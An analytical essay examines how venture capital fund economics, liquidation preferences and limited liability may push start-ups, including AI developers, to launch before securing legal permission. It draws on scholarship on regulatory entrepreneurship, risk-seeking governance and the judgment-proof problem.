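# Venture Capital and the Practice of Building First and Seeking Permission Later in AI

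## How venture funds make money, and what "permission" means

Venture capital (VC) is money that a pooled fund invests in young companies in exchange for shares it hopes to sell later at a large gain. *Adventure Capital*, by the law professor Elizabeth Pollman, cites an estimate that venture funds back less than 1% of the companies started in the United States each year but nearly half of those that go public. Apple and Intel grew with venture money, as did the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic more recently.

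Critics of venture capital argue that its way of making money favours companies that treat laws and safety rules as obstacles to evade. Such a company builds a product and wins users before dealing with permission. To assess this criticism, we need to understand how venture funds make money and distinguish the several situations that the word "permission" covers.

### Who puts the money in, and who manages it

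A venture fund is usually a limited partnership. Its limited partners, mostly pension funds, university endowments, insurance companies and wealthy individuals, supply nearly all the money and take no part in choosing companies. The general partner, which is the venture capital firm, picks the investments and oversees them.

The general partner earns an annual management fee and a share of the fund's profit, called carried interest. In *Venture Capital Limited Partnership Agreements*, Litvak gives the common ranges as 2 to 2.5% of committed capital for the fee and 20 to 25% of profit for carried interest.

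These charges raise the return that a fund needs from its investments. *Venture Fund Economics*, a blog post by a fund manager, sets the minimum attractive return at two dollars for every dollar a limited partner invests. A $100 million fund that charges a flat 2% annual fee for ten years spends $20 million on fees and has $80 million to invest in companies. For the limited partners to end with $200 million after a 20% profit share, the fund must collect $225 million. Its investments therefore have to return about 2.8 times their cost on average, including the failures.

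The fund also has a deadline. Pollman puts the usual term at ten to twelve years, after which the partners expect cash rather than shares. The general partner is under pressure well before that, because it typically starts raising its next fund around the midpoint of the current one and needs something impressive to show by then.

American venture capital owes much of its size to a change in the law. Until 1979, federal rules discouraged pension managers from making such risky investments. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, lobbied heavily for the looser standard that replaced them. According to Pollman, new commitments to venture funds were $100 million to $200 million a year in the 1970s and passed $4 billion a year in the 1980s.

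### Rounds, preferred shares and exit

Funds usually invest in a company in rounds, each sized to carry it to an agreed milestone, such as a working product or a certain number of users. If the company misses the milestone, the investors can decline to put in more. A start-up that needs another round in eighteen months therefore has a strong reason to show growth by then.

In return, the investors receive convertible preferred shares with a liquidation preference, the right to a set sum from a sale before founders and employees receive anything. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for 20% of a company, with a preference equal to what it paid. If the company sells for $10 million or less, the fund takes everything. If it sells for $30 million, a 20% share would be worth only $6 million, so the fund takes its $10 million instead and the others divide the remaining $20 million. Above $50 million,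 the fund does better by converting to ordinary shares and taking 20% of the sale, which comes to $100 million if the company sells for $500 million.

Preferred shares usually carry control rights as well as financial ones. Venture investors traditionally bargain for board seats, voting rights and a veto over certain major decisions. Some have moved towards founder-friendly terms, which leave founders in control of the board and hard to remove. Lerner and Nanda, in *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, list the industry's weaker emphasis on corporate governance among their three main concerns about it. An investor who has signed away control may have as much trouble pushing a founder to break a rule as stopping a founder from breaking one.

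An exit is when investors turn their shares into money, usually through a sale of the company or a stock-market listing. Until then the gains exist only on paper, as many do now. The trade association NVCA (2026) reports that only 18 venture-backed companies went public in the third quarter of 2026, while 992 private companies worth over $1 billion each had a combined valuation of $5.7 trillion. In *The cracks in venture are beginning to show*, Garfinkle (2026) reports that exits were still scarce in mid-November, as Anthropic prepared to list.

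### Why one company matters more than the other nine

Venture funds depend on power-law returns, in which one or two investments produce most of a fund's gains. The table shows a hypothetical fund that invests $8 million in each of ten companies.

| Companies | Invested ($m) | Multiple of cost | Returned ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four that fail outright | 32 | 0 | 0 |
| Two sold at a loss | 16 | 0.5 | 8 |
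| Two modest gains | 16 | 1.5 | 24 |
| One good result | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| One outlier | 8 | 20 | 160 |
| **All ten** | **80** | **2.8** | **224** |

This fund roughly doubles its limited partners' money. Without the outlier, it would collect $64 million, well short of the $100 million they put in. Turning one of the four failures into a modest gain would add $12 million, while raising the outlier's return from 20 times its cost to 30 would add $80 million. A general partner with limited time therefore has more reason to spend it on the outlier than on a failing company.

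Real portfolios broadly follow this pattern. Dixon (2015), in *Performance Data and the 'Babe Ruth' Effect in Venture Capital*, reported that about 6% of the investments in the records of Horsley Bridge, a firm that invests in many venture funds, produced about 60% of all returns. The best funds lost money on individual companies more often than good funds did, but made up for it with bigger winners, which returned almost 70 times their cost on average, compared with about 20 times for the good funds. Evans's *In praise of failure* draws on the same records, which cover some 7,000 investments made between 1985 and 2014, and adds that around half returned less than they cost. Both writers worked at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm in which Horsley Bridge invests, so their accounts are not independent evidence. Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, reported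 even more frequent losses in a separate dataset, where 65% of financings lost money and only 4% returned ten times their cost or more.

The hypothetical fund is lucky by those odds. If each company had an independent 6% chance of a tenfold return, a fund of ten companies would have a 46% chance of holding at least one such company. At 4%, the fund's chance drops to about a third.

This arithmetic limits which companies a fund can invest in. Pollman quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who holds that every company in a good portfolio "must have the potential to succeed at vast scale". A sound regional business that will probably triple in value over ten years does not meet that standard, but a company that might transform an industry does, even if it might also run into a regulator and collapse. If it collapses, the fund loses only its $8 million, as it would in any other failure, though a founder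 may see that risk differently.

AI has pushed the pattern to an extreme. The rocket company SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, listed in the first half of 2026 at $1.7 trillion. PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026) projected that this listing and the expected listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would generate more value than all exits by American venture-backed companies since 2000. According to NVCA, AI companies received 82.7% of the $515.8 billion invested in the United States through September. Those totals include money from investors other than classic ten-year funds. As Pollman notes in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Dynamic Views of Startup Governance and Failure*, mutual funds, private equity investors and sovereign wealth funds now also invest in later-stage start-ups, and their deadlines and incentives may differ.

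### Four kinds of constraint

The clearest case of permission is prior approval, a rule that a product may not be sold until an authority allows it. Most American cities used to regulate taxis this way, requiring each cab to have a licence or medallion and issuing few of them. A company that launches without a required approval breaks the law immediately, even if no one is harmed.

Under after-the-fact liability, a company may launch without asking anyone, but faces fines or damages once its product has broken a rule or done harm. Because these penalties come late and their size is uncertain, companies are tempted to treat them as a business expense. Liability can still destroy a company. The music-sharing service Napster went bankrupt after it gave up trying to comply with a court's injunction.

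A legal gray area is conduct that existing law neither clearly allows nor clearly forbids. New technology often creates gray areas because legislators did not have it in mind when they wrote the law. But *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Barry and Pollman, 2016; final version 2017) points out that a motivated founder can often create one deliberately. Even where the words of a statute plainly cover the business, the founder can argue that officials never considered such a business when they wrote them. So when a company describes its legal position as "unclear", it may be reading the law honestly, or it may be starting a campaign to change it.

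The last category is safety measures that no law requires. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) might consider spending two extra months testing a model before release. If no statute requires the tests, skipping them does not evade the law. Critics may still have good reason to call the decision imprudent, but evidence of law-breaking will not settle that dispute.

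The slogan about asking forgiveness instead of permission best fits activities that require prior approval, which is where its famous examples come from. It fits frontier AI less well. PitchBook-NVCA's policy summary for mid-2026 describes a US administration that favoured voluntary coordination over licensing, and developers did not need a federal licence to launch a new model. Current disputes over AI mostly concern liability, gray areas and voluntary safety, so lessons from companies that ignored a permit system may not apply.

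### Changing the law, lobbying, and working within the rules

Some companies go beyond testing the rules and plan from the start to change them. Pollman and Barry (2017) call this regulatory entrepreneurship, which means going into a business where changing the law is "a significant part of the business plan". Tesla is one of their examples. Its founders judged from the beginning that selling directly to customers was critical to the business, but many states barred carmakers from doing so.

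Ordinary lobbying usually protects a business that is already legal and profitable. American carmakers, for example, have long fought stricter fuel-efficiency rules, which raise their costs but don't make carmaking illegal. A regulatory entrepreneur's business plan depends on changing the law, so a political defeat can leave them with no business.

Arranging a business to fit existing rules is a separate practice. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when parties change the form of a transaction, but not its substance, to get better legal treatment. For example, a firm might split itself into two companies so that each stays under a size threshold. Such a firm would want the threshold to stay in place.

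None of these labels indicates whether a company obeys the law in the meantime. Google went into self-driving cars expecting to persuade states to allow them on their roads, which makes it a regulatory entrepreneur in that business. A company can do that kind of persuading without breaking any rules. Another company may dump waste illegally for years without wanting to change the law. Barry and Pollman also concede that their category is a matter of degree, since there is no fixed point at which legal change becomes important enough to a business plan to count.

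### Three rival explanations

Suppose, then, that venture-backed companies do turn up again and again in stories about evaded rules. Three explanations compete, and they can be mixed.

A selection effect means investors pick firms already willing to evade rules. A treatment effect means taking venture money makes a firm more willing to evade rules. Survivorship bias is the error of judging a strategy by its famous successes because its failures are forgotten.

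A hypothetical scooter-rental company raises $20 million and soon afterwards fills a city's pavements with scooters without a permit. If selection explains this, the founders would have done the same with their own savings, only with fewer scooters. If treatment explains it, they meant to apply for permits until their investors wanted the company in ten cities by the next funding round. If the pattern is an illusion created by survivorship bias, dozens of firms tried the same thing, with and without venture money, but most had their scooters impounded and the public remembers the one that won.

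Timing helps separate selection from treatment. If selection explains the difference between funded and unfunded firms, it should already be visible before the first investment and should not widen afterwards. Under treatment, funded firms' conduct should change once the money arrives, compared with similar unfunded firms. Even that comparison can mislead, because investors may choose firms that were about to turn aggressive anyway. Better evidence would come from a sudden change in the supply of money that was unrelated to the firms. The 1979 pension rule is the sort of event that could provide it, though a large increase in money also lets investors fund companies they would once have turned away, so selection changes too.

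Comparing firms by who controls the board offers another test of whether investors push firms into evasion. If they do so through the board, evasion should be most common where investors control it and rarer under founder-friendly terms. The opposite pattern would suggest that bold founders choose evasion and that investors have merely stopped restraining them. Investors' influence could even reduce evasion. Pollman cites research finding that venture capitalists add value both by screening companies and by monitoring them afterwards, and a board member who monitors a company closely may well insist on a compliance officer.

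Even if investors only selected founders who were already willing to ignore permit rules, and did not make them more willing, the investors would still bear some responsibility for the harm. Their money lets such a founder put out twelve thousand scooters instead of twelve, which can do much more damage.

Correcting for survivorship bias requires a list of every firm that tried the strategy, whether or not it succeeded. Barry and Pollman's examples include some failures. Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo both ended in bankruptcy, and ResponsibleOhio spent more than $20 million on a failed ballot measure that would have given its backers the exclusive right to grow recreational marijuana in the state. Three cases are not enough to estimate a failure rate, and a complete list would be hard to compile because a start-up that a city shuts down in its first month seldom leaves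 much of a record.

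## When changing the law is part of the business plan

A company that plans to change the law has to survive until the law changes. Pollman and Barry describe how such companies manage this and when the plan is likely to work. Their article is legal theory based on well-known cases, mostly American companies of the early 2010s.

### From gray area to new law

The fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel followed the whole sequence. Their customers paid to enter online contests, picked imaginary teams of real athletes and won money if those athletes played well. The companies went ahead even though it was unclear whether state gambling bans covered such contests. By October 2015 they were operating in 45 states and avoiding the other five, whose laws looked unfavorable. Pollman and Barry observe that companies in this position usually adopt whichever reading of the law suits them, care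 little at first whether it is correct, and continue at least until an official objects.

Meanwhile the company tries to become too big to ban by attracting so many users that enforcing the law becomes politically risky for officials. DraftKings and FanDuel each spent more than $100 million on television advertising and signed up tens of thousands of users a day. Neither had shown that it could make a profit, but each was worth close to $1 billion on paper. Yishan Wong, an investor and former head of Reddit whom Pollman and Barry quote, described the strategy as a race in which an internet company can build a large market before established businesses notice it and officials debate, draft, pass and enforce a rule.

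In November 2015, New York's attorney general ordered DraftKings and FanDuel to stop taking entries in the state, and both companies appealed to their users. In its public reply, DraftKings cited its half a million customers in New York. FanDuel had already collected more than 145,000 signatures in two weeks on a petition to protect the "right to play fantasy sports". Uber and Airbnb rallied their users in much the same way.

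Such companies also lobby conventionally. FanDuel worked with state legislators on consumer protections, such as age checks, that would let it keep operating. Tesla spent over half a million dollars a year on lobbyists in Texas, including a trusted adviser to the governor. New York legalised paid fantasy contests in 2016, but Pollman and Barry point out that a company does not always need a new statute, because a credible promise from officials not to enforce the existing law is just as good.

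### When the plan is likely to work

The company must be able to gain users quickly. A software company can do this because adding another user costs almost nothing, but an advertising agency can't because it tailors its work to each client. The company must also be able to reach its users and get them to act. That is easier if they use the product often and it matters to them, and if the company knows where they live and can direct their complaints to the right representative.

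A company has a better chance of changing the law if both rich and ordinary people like its product. Pollman and Barry cite research finding that American policy is most likely to change when high earners want it to. But working people attract more sympathy in a campaign. For years, Tesla's cheapest car cost about $70,000, so the company had few financially struggling customers to feature in advertisements.

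A company can pay civil fines out of its investors' money, and if the fines are low enough, it may never need to change the law. The threat of prison is a much stronger deterrent. Some states make it a felony to run an unlicensed money-transfer business, which has made mobile-payment companies more cautious.

Local and state rules are easier to change than national ones, partly because local politics is cheaper. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had spent about $30 million, compared with roughly $7 billion spent on all federal elections in 2012. A company can also start in friendly cities and survive a defeat in a hostile one. Under a national rule, a single loss can end the business, particularly in federal court, where judges serve for life and have little reason to heed a petition. Napster gained publicity and users from the lawsuit against it, but neither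 helped it in court.

Companies have occasionally won at the national level. Makers of video recorders won a copyright case in the Supreme Court in 1984. Federal Express won the deregulation of air cargo in 1977, a year after it began lobbying hard, but it had help it could not have arranged. Its largest competitor switched sides, and the head of its regulator was an ally.

### Why start-ups suit the strategy

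A start-up that doesn't yet have a profitable business has little to lose by trying to change the law, whereas an established firm may damage a business that already makes money. Pollman and Barry add that established firms worry more about bad press, have more layers of management and attract staff who prefer stability. Start-ups can hire people who specialise in rapid growth and find investors willing to fund years of losses.

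Google still behaved like a start-up after it became large. Its founders held enough voting power that outside shareholders could not stop them from spending on self-driving cars. Those shareholders still grew uneasy about such projects, and Google reorganised in 2015 partly in response. These investors pressed for restraint, but unlike venture funds hoping for one exceptionally large return, they owned shares in a listed company with a profitable business to protect.

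In Pollman and Barry's theory, venture capital mainly gives a company time to gain users and wait for the law to change while it loses money. In *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a 2023 interview in The Regulatory Review, Pollman said that start-ups and their investors may accept the uncertainty of legal change if the business opportunity is large. That is equally consistent with a selection effect, in which investors choose companies that already plan to change the law, and a treatment effect, in which a company with enough money to become too big to ban may try something it would otherwise have thought hopeless.

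### A chatbot, a music generator and a frontier model

The table applies the conditions to three AI products: a chatbot for the general public, a song generator trained on copyrighted recordings without a licence, and a frontier model that other companies also build into their own products.

| Condition | Chatbot | Music generator | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains users quickly | Yes, though every answer uses computing power | Yes, at a similar cost | Yes, but only after a large investment in training |
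| Can reach and stir its users | Easy to reach; attachment varies | Easy to reach; few depend on it for income | Harder, as many people use it through other companies' products |
| Appeals to rich and ordinary people | Yes | Partly; many musicians may object | Yes, though often indirectly |
| Risks fines rather than prison | Usually, but unlicensed medical practice can be a crime | Yes, but damages can be ruinous | Depends on the rule; a government may simply block release |
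| Faces local or state rules | Often | No, copyright is federal | Partly, but the strongest powers are national |
| Has little to lose | If the company is new | If the company is new | No |

Chatbots fit the theory best, but their makers often have no law to change, because a general-purpose chatbot mostly faces liability only after it causes harm. The theory becomes more useful when a chatbot gives medical or legal advice, since states license doctors and lawyers. As with taxi regulation, these licences protect established professions as well as the public, and many users might complain if officials took the service away.

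However, popularity would not protect the chatbot company from private lawsuits. Kang points out in *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* that the strategy works only when the government enforces the rule. Parents who believe a chatbot harmed their child will not drop their case just because other people enjoy using it.

This limitation hurts the music generator far more, because record companies can enforce copyright themselves in federal court, as they did against Napster. No executive would go to prison, but few start-ups could pay the damages. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so 10,000 recordings could cost $1.5 billion. The company's best hope may be to persuade a court that existing law already permits its product, as the makers of video recorders did. A large user base could still help in a settlement, since record companies might prefer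 taking a share of a growing business to destroying it.

A frontier developer's main problem is that a national government can stop it everywhere at once. US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline for 18 days in 2026, according to an opinion piece from the advocacy group Economic Security Project. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and to report malicious activity, but it reserved the right to reimpose them. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no mandatory licensing system existed.

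Neither company was too big to restrain, and both had far more to lose than the start-ups that Pollman and Barry had in mind. Size may still give a frontier developer some protection. The controls on Anthropic lasted less than three weeks, and a government that uses a company's models, or fears falling behind another country, has its own reasons to want those models available again.

### Does the public gain?

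Pollman and Barry are cautiously optimistic about companies that make changing the law part of their business plan. Some laws greatly benefit a small group and slightly harm everyone else. The group fights to keep the law, and few others bother to oppose it. In 75 years, New York City added only about 1,000 taxi medallions to its original 12,000 or so. Passengers who wanted more cabs had no organisation to represent them until ride-hailing companies recruited them.

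Kang defends such companies on democratic grounds. If Uber had obeyed an early order from San Francisco to stop, few people would have tried ordering a ride by phone, and most voters would have had no opinion about the rules that prevented it. Kang argues that a company that starts without permission gives the public some experience to judge from and makes officials decide whether an old rule still makes sense. He compares the process to a referendum, which companies can lose. Bird and Lime, which rented out electric scooters, reached 125 cities and 10 million rides within a year of launching. But their scooters cluttered the pavements, and cities restricted and impounded them without much public protest.

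A weakness of the comparison with a referendum is that a referendum means less if the losing side can take the question to a higher level of government and win there, as happened in one of Kang's own examples. In 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, rejected the position of Uber and Lyft on ride-sharing rules by 56% to 44%. The companies left the city, then got the rules they wanted from the state legislature, which overrode Austin's.

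A product may also harm people who don't use it. Pollman and Barry imagine a town that relaxes its water-pollution rules even though this harms cities downstream. The change might be popular in the town and still do more harm than good. They add that popularity is a poor guide when people don't know what they are giving up. Both problems arise with AI. Musicians may lose work to a music generator that its users love, and if a frontier model helped someone carry out a cyberattack, many of the victims might never have used it. A chatbot's users can tell whether it answers quickly, but not how carefully the company tested it.

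A company that attacks a bad law may settle for an exception that helps only itself. In New Jersey, Tesla won an exception that allowed direct sales only by makers of zero-emission cars that held a state licence before 2014, which in effect meant Tesla. Elio Motors, which planned to sell a $6,800 car, would not have qualified for a similar exception in Washington State.

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, gives a stronger defence of what he calls evasive entrepreneurs. He compares them to people who practise civil disobedience, which he argues is a useful way to correct laws that no longer fit new realities. Kang sympathises with the companies but does not think they had the moral purpose of civil-rights protesters. The companies had wealthy backers and expensive lobbyists, and they wanted profit. Uber even used software to hide its cars from officials, which is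 hard to reconcile with civil disobedience or with Kang's appeal to public judgement. Thierer's argument is strongest against rules that mainly protect existing businesses, and much weaker as a defence of a company that evades a rule meant to protect third parties.

In *Why We Need to Stop Subsidizing Venture Capitalists*, Allen argues that investors often present avoiding rules as innovation. One of her financial technology examples is Earnin, which gives workers early access to their wages. It avoids state caps on interest by saying that it does not make loans, although such products can cost as much as a payday loan. Another is the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which she argues would have far fewer assets to list if securities laws applied properly. She argues that companies like these profit from avoiding the law, grow, and then lobby to make their exemption permanent.

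According to Allen, investors take an active part in this. They choose the companies, advise them, promote them and lobby for them, but limited liability means they can lose only what they invested. She argues that they would be less likely to encourage law-breaking if they had to pay for the violations. Her examples cannot confirm this causal claim because they include no comparable firms without venture money. Limited liability also protects shareholders in ordinary companies, so it cannot by itself explain why venture-backed firms would behave worse.

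Her criticism does suggest a way to test AI products, by asking how much of their advantage would remain if they followed the same rules as their competitors. A music generator might lose much of its advantage if its developer had to pay for every recording used in training, but a frontier model could still do things older products cannot, whatever rules its developer had avoided.

Critics of the "Silicon Valley Consensus", the belief that venture-funded technology is the natural remedy for social problems, argue more broadly that governments keep the formal power to decide but increasingly just ratify what companies have already done. Once enough people depend on a product, officials allow a trial, sign a contract, write the new practice into law or decline to enforce a rule. This is partly because a venture fund can survive many failures, whereas a single failure may badly damage an elected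 official politically.

This could explain why officials so often compromise, but it does not hold in every case. Cities restricted the scooter companies, New York City eventually enforced tight limits on short-term rentals, and the US government held back Anthropic's models. A compromise can also be a real decision, as when a city legalises a service but requires insurance and background checks instead of simply approving what the company was already doing.

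### What theory can settle without data

In legal theory, a company may do better by launching first and seeking permission later if penalties are light, officials are slow and investors will fund losses. The theory also suggests looking for such companies in local markets, where they sell popular products under rules that only officials enforce. It cannot establish how common these companies are or how often they succeed.

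Pollman and Barry drew their conditions from famous cases, so those cases are not independent evidence for them. The scooter companies are a better test because their boom came later. They had an app and willing investors, grew rapidly and faced mostly local rules, yet they struggled. Their experience suggests adding a condition that the product should not visibly annoy people who don't use it.

Pollman told The Regulatory Review that one could judge success by asking whether a company obtained the legal change it wanted, or whether consumers and others were better off in the long run. The first question is usually much easier to answer, and a company can succeed by that measure while leaving the public worse off.

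*Corporate Political Activism 5.0* (Simmons 2018), a review of Pollman and Barry's article, asks whether companies that set out to change the law are also more prone to overly aggressive competition and weak internal controls. Uber's scandals prompted the question, but one notorious company is not enough evidence to answer it.

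## Why an investor may prefer the risk that a founder would avoid

Venture investors may be more willing than founders to take a legal risk. A fund owns shares in many companies and can absorb the loss of one, whereas a founder usually has most of their wealth and several years of work in a single company. Broughman and Wansley (2023) build a theory on this difference in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, arguing that venture investors persuade cautious founders to take larger risks, including legal ones, and reward them for it. Pollman and Barry, by contrast, treat venture investors mainly as a source of money for companies that hope to change the law.

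### Investors as monitors

Since about 1990, most scholars have described venture investors as monitors with two problems. Before investing, they know less about the company than its founder does, so they may overpay for a weak one. Afterwards, the founder may slack off or spend the money on perks. Funding in rounds lets investors stop funding the company, and board seats let them watch the founder and sometimes replace them. The liquidation preference leaves the founder with less after a poor result, which should deter founders who don't believe in their own plans.

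William Sahlman and Ronald Gilson, who developed the monitoring view, worried that preferred shares would make founders reckless. A founder who receives nothing until the investors have recovered their money holds something like a stock option. The founder gets nothing from either a disaster or a mediocre sale, but a great deal from a huge success. Sahlman and Gilson expected investors on the board to restrain founders.

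Broughman and Wansley think investors usually want more risk than founders do. They point out that investors have been leaving founders in control for longer, which is odd if monitoring makes companies more valuable. A common explanation is that funds now compete harder for the best companies, but Lerner and Nanda have asked why funds would compete by giving up oversight rather than by paying more for shares.

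Broughman and Wansley argue that a higher price leaves the founder with more shares in a company on which they already depend too heavily. Giving the founder an extra dollar of expected gain costs the fund a dollar, but a cautious founder values it at less because they may never receive it. Protection against failure can be worth more to the founder than it costs the fund.

### A safe plan and a risky one

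In one example, a company needs $20 million, which a fund supplies in two equal rounds. After the first round, the founder chooses between two plans, each with four equally likely outcomes. The safe plan produces a company worth $12 million, $25 million, $20 million or $75 million, an average of $33 million. The risky plan produces a worthless company in two outcomes and one worth $50 million or $150 million in the other two, an average of $50 million. A fund with many other investments prefers the risky plan.

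The founder has no other wealth and values each additional dollar less than the one before. Broughman and Wansley represent this by measuring the founder's satisfaction, or utility, as the square root of the payout in millions of dollars. A $1 million payout has a utility of 1, and a $4 million payout has a utility of 2. This founder would therefore accept a guaranteed $1 million instead of a 50% chance of $4 million, although the gamble is worth $2 million on average.

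The founder's choice depends on what kind of shares the fund holds. The table compares ordinary shares with participating preferred shares, which let the fund recover its $20 million first and then take a percentage of the rest. The amounts are what remains after the fund takes any preference and its second-round percentage. Its first-round percentage is not deducted, because it reduces the founder's payout by the same proportion under both plans.

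| Fund's shares and founder's plan | Four outcomes ($m) | Average ($m) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, safe | 5.5, 11.5, 15.8, 59.2 | 23 | 4.4 |
| Ordinary, risky | 0, 30, 0, 130 | 40 | 4.2 |
| Preferred, safe | 0, 5, 0, 55 | 15 | 2.4 |
| Preferred, risky | 0, 20, 0, 120 | 35 | 3.9 |

The founder picks the safe plan if the fund holds ordinary shares, because that plan always pays the founder something. If the fund holds preferred shares, the founder gets nothing in the two worst outcomes of either plan, so the safe plan loses its main advantage and the founder picks the risky one.

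A cautious founder might refuse to sell preferred shares, but the fund pays much more for them because it expects the founder to choose the more valuable plan. With preferred shares, the fund receives the first $10 million and only 14.3% of what remains, compared with 43.5% of the company if it buys ordinary shares. In the example, that difference is enough for the founder to accept.

The fund can make the deal more attractive by letting the founder sell some shares early. Suppose it offers to buy $2 million of the founder's shares in the second round if the company has done well so far. The founder's average payout is still $30 million, because the fund pays a fair price. But if the company later collapses, the founder keeps $2 million instead of nothing. This raises the deal's value to the founder from the equivalent of $12.75 million in certain cash to $15.2 million.

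It is hard to write a contract that requires a founder to choose the risky plan, or one that promises to buy the founder's shares later. Broughman and Wansley therefore describe an implicit bargain that rests on the fund's reputation. The fund signals that founders who aim for very rapid growth will be able to sell some shares, keep their jobs through a difficult period, and get help finding a new job if the company fails.

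Comparing firms by who controls the board may not isolate investors' influence, because an investor without control can still reward founders for taking risks. Even if evasion were most common in founder-controlled companies, investors might have paid cautious founders to take more risk.

Broughman and Wansley chose numbers that make the founder's choice between a founder-friendly fund and a monitoring one close, and they acknowledge that other numbers could change the results. The kind of preferred share also matters. With convertible preferred shares, described earlier, the fund must choose between its preference and its percentage. Near the price at which the fund would convert, these shares can discourage a founder from taking risks. Broughman and Wansley think the two kinds work similarly in practice, because most start-ups either fail to repay their investors or aim for sales far above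 that price.

The example involves no lawbreaking. Its risky plan is also the more valuable one, so an investor who persuades a founder to choose it may benefit everyone. Broughman and Wansley extend the argument to regulatory entrepreneurship because it also carries a real chance of total failure and a small chance of an enormous gain.

Researchers cannot observe what investors tell founders in private, so the evidence consists mostly of public statements and well-known cases. The most direct case is Zenefits, an insurance start-up. Its chief executive recalled that when he told a board member from Andreessen Horowitz that he planned to hire 20 salespeople by the end of 2014, the board member said the target should be five times higher. Zenefits let salespeople sell insurance without licences until regulators in Washington State, where this is a felony, began to investigate. Nothing in the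 account suggests that the board member asked for unlicensed sales, but having to hire five times as many salespeople makes it tempting to skip the licensing exam.

A court case provides better evidence that investors gamble. In early 2015 Good Technology was running out of cash, but a venture investor on its board refused to sell it for less than $1.5 billion. BlackBerry bought it that September for $425 million, of which ordinary shareholders received only $40 million. Some of them sued, and the judge saw evidence that the directors' financial interests had made them "more risk-seeking than a loyal fiduciary". At that stage the judge had to read the evidence in the shareholders' favour, and the parties settled for $52 million before trial. But investors don't always hold out for a higher price. In another case, over the sale of Trados, the investors had pressed for a quick sale so that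 they could spend their time on companies with more potential.

Wansley (2026) lists an empirical study in progress, *De-Risking the Founder*, with Broughman, Yifat Aran and Robert Bartlett. It may provide a systematic test.

### Launching first or asking first

An invented example applies the same reasoning to a decision about permission. A company can launch its product before the law is settled, which gives it a small chance of dominating a new market. Or it can ask for permission first, which is more likely to succeed but gives competitors time to catch up. In either case, failure leaves the company worth nothing. The fund owns 20% of the company and the founder 50%, and the example ignores liquidation preferences.

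| | Launch first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 15% | 60% |
| Value of the company if it succeeds | $3 billion | $200 million |
| Average value of the company | $450 million | $120 million |
| Average value of the fund's 20% | $90 million | $24 million |
| Founder's utility from owning 50% | 5.8 | 6.0 |

The fund strongly prefers to launch, and would still do so if the chance of success were only 5%. A founder with square-root utility and no other wealth slightly prefers asking, with a 60% chance of $100 million, to launching, with a 15% chance of $1.5 billion.

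The fund could change the founder's mind by agreeing to buy some of the founder's shares early. Suppose the launch has a 30% chance of attracting millions of users, and the company then has an even chance of getting the law changed. Once it has the users, but before the law is settled, the company is worth $1.5 billion. If the fund promises to buy $10 million of the founder's shares at that point, the founder's utility from launching rises from 5.8 to about 6.3, which is enough to make the founder prefer launching. At a fair price, the promise costs the fund nothing on average.

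A government could try to deter the fund by fining the company, but a failed company has no money to pay, so the fine matters only if the launch succeeds. The fine would have to exceed $2.2 billion for the fund to prefer asking first. At $2.2 billion, the company would have $800 million of its value left, and the fund's 15% chance of owning a fifth of that would be worth $24 million, the same as asking first. The $1.5 billion in copyright damages that a music generator might owe for 10,000 recordings would not be enough.

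Launching first is worth $330 million more on average than asking first, so it is worse for society if it adds more than that in expected harm to other people. This comparison is crude because it ignores what customers gain beyond the price they pay and counts sales taken from competitors as new wealth. The fine has to be $2.2 billion to offset the $330 million advantage because the government can collect it only 15% of the time.

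### When a company cannot pay for the harm it causes

Limited liability caps what victims can recover as well as what investors can lose. Suppose that launching first also brings a 10% chance of an accident that causes $5 billion of harm, whether or not the business succeeds. The expected harm is $500 million, which makes launching clearly worse for society. But victims could collect at most $3 billion from a successful company and nothing from a failed one. The company would pay only $45 million on average, and the fund would still want to launch because its expected return would fall only from $90 million to $81 million.

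*Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) describes how, under limited liability, a company can be a good investment for its owners even when its value to society is negative.

The economic analysis of people who cannot pay for the harm they do comes largely from Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. This leads people to take up dangerous activities too often and to take too little care once they have started. Shavell's example of the first is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant even though an accident there could cost billions.

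In the simplest version of Shavell's model, someone who would bear the whole loss *L* chooses the level of care *x* that minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, where *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident. If their assets *y* are smaller than *L*, they minimise *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and so take less care.

For example, a start-up with $80 million could spend $1 million on a safety test that would reduce the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The test would be worth $5 million to society. If the company were liable for every accident, the test would reduce its expected payment by only $800,000, so it would skip the test. Under a negligence rule, which excuses companies that took proper care, running the test would remove the entire expected payment of $1.6 million, so the company would run it. Shavell also concludes that inability to pay weakens incentives less under negligence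 than under strict liability.

Insurance is unlikely to solve the problem unless the law requires it. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005) models individuals but expects many of the conclusions to apply to firms as well.

Companies do seem to respond to these incentives, although the examples here come from outside venture capital. Hansmann and Kraakman cite research finding that between 1967 and 1980 the formation of small firms rose noticeably in hazardous industries compared with industry overall. The research did not report how many of those firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Hansmann and Kraakman also mention tobacco companies that publicly acknowledged moving risky activities into separate subsidiaries to limit their liability.

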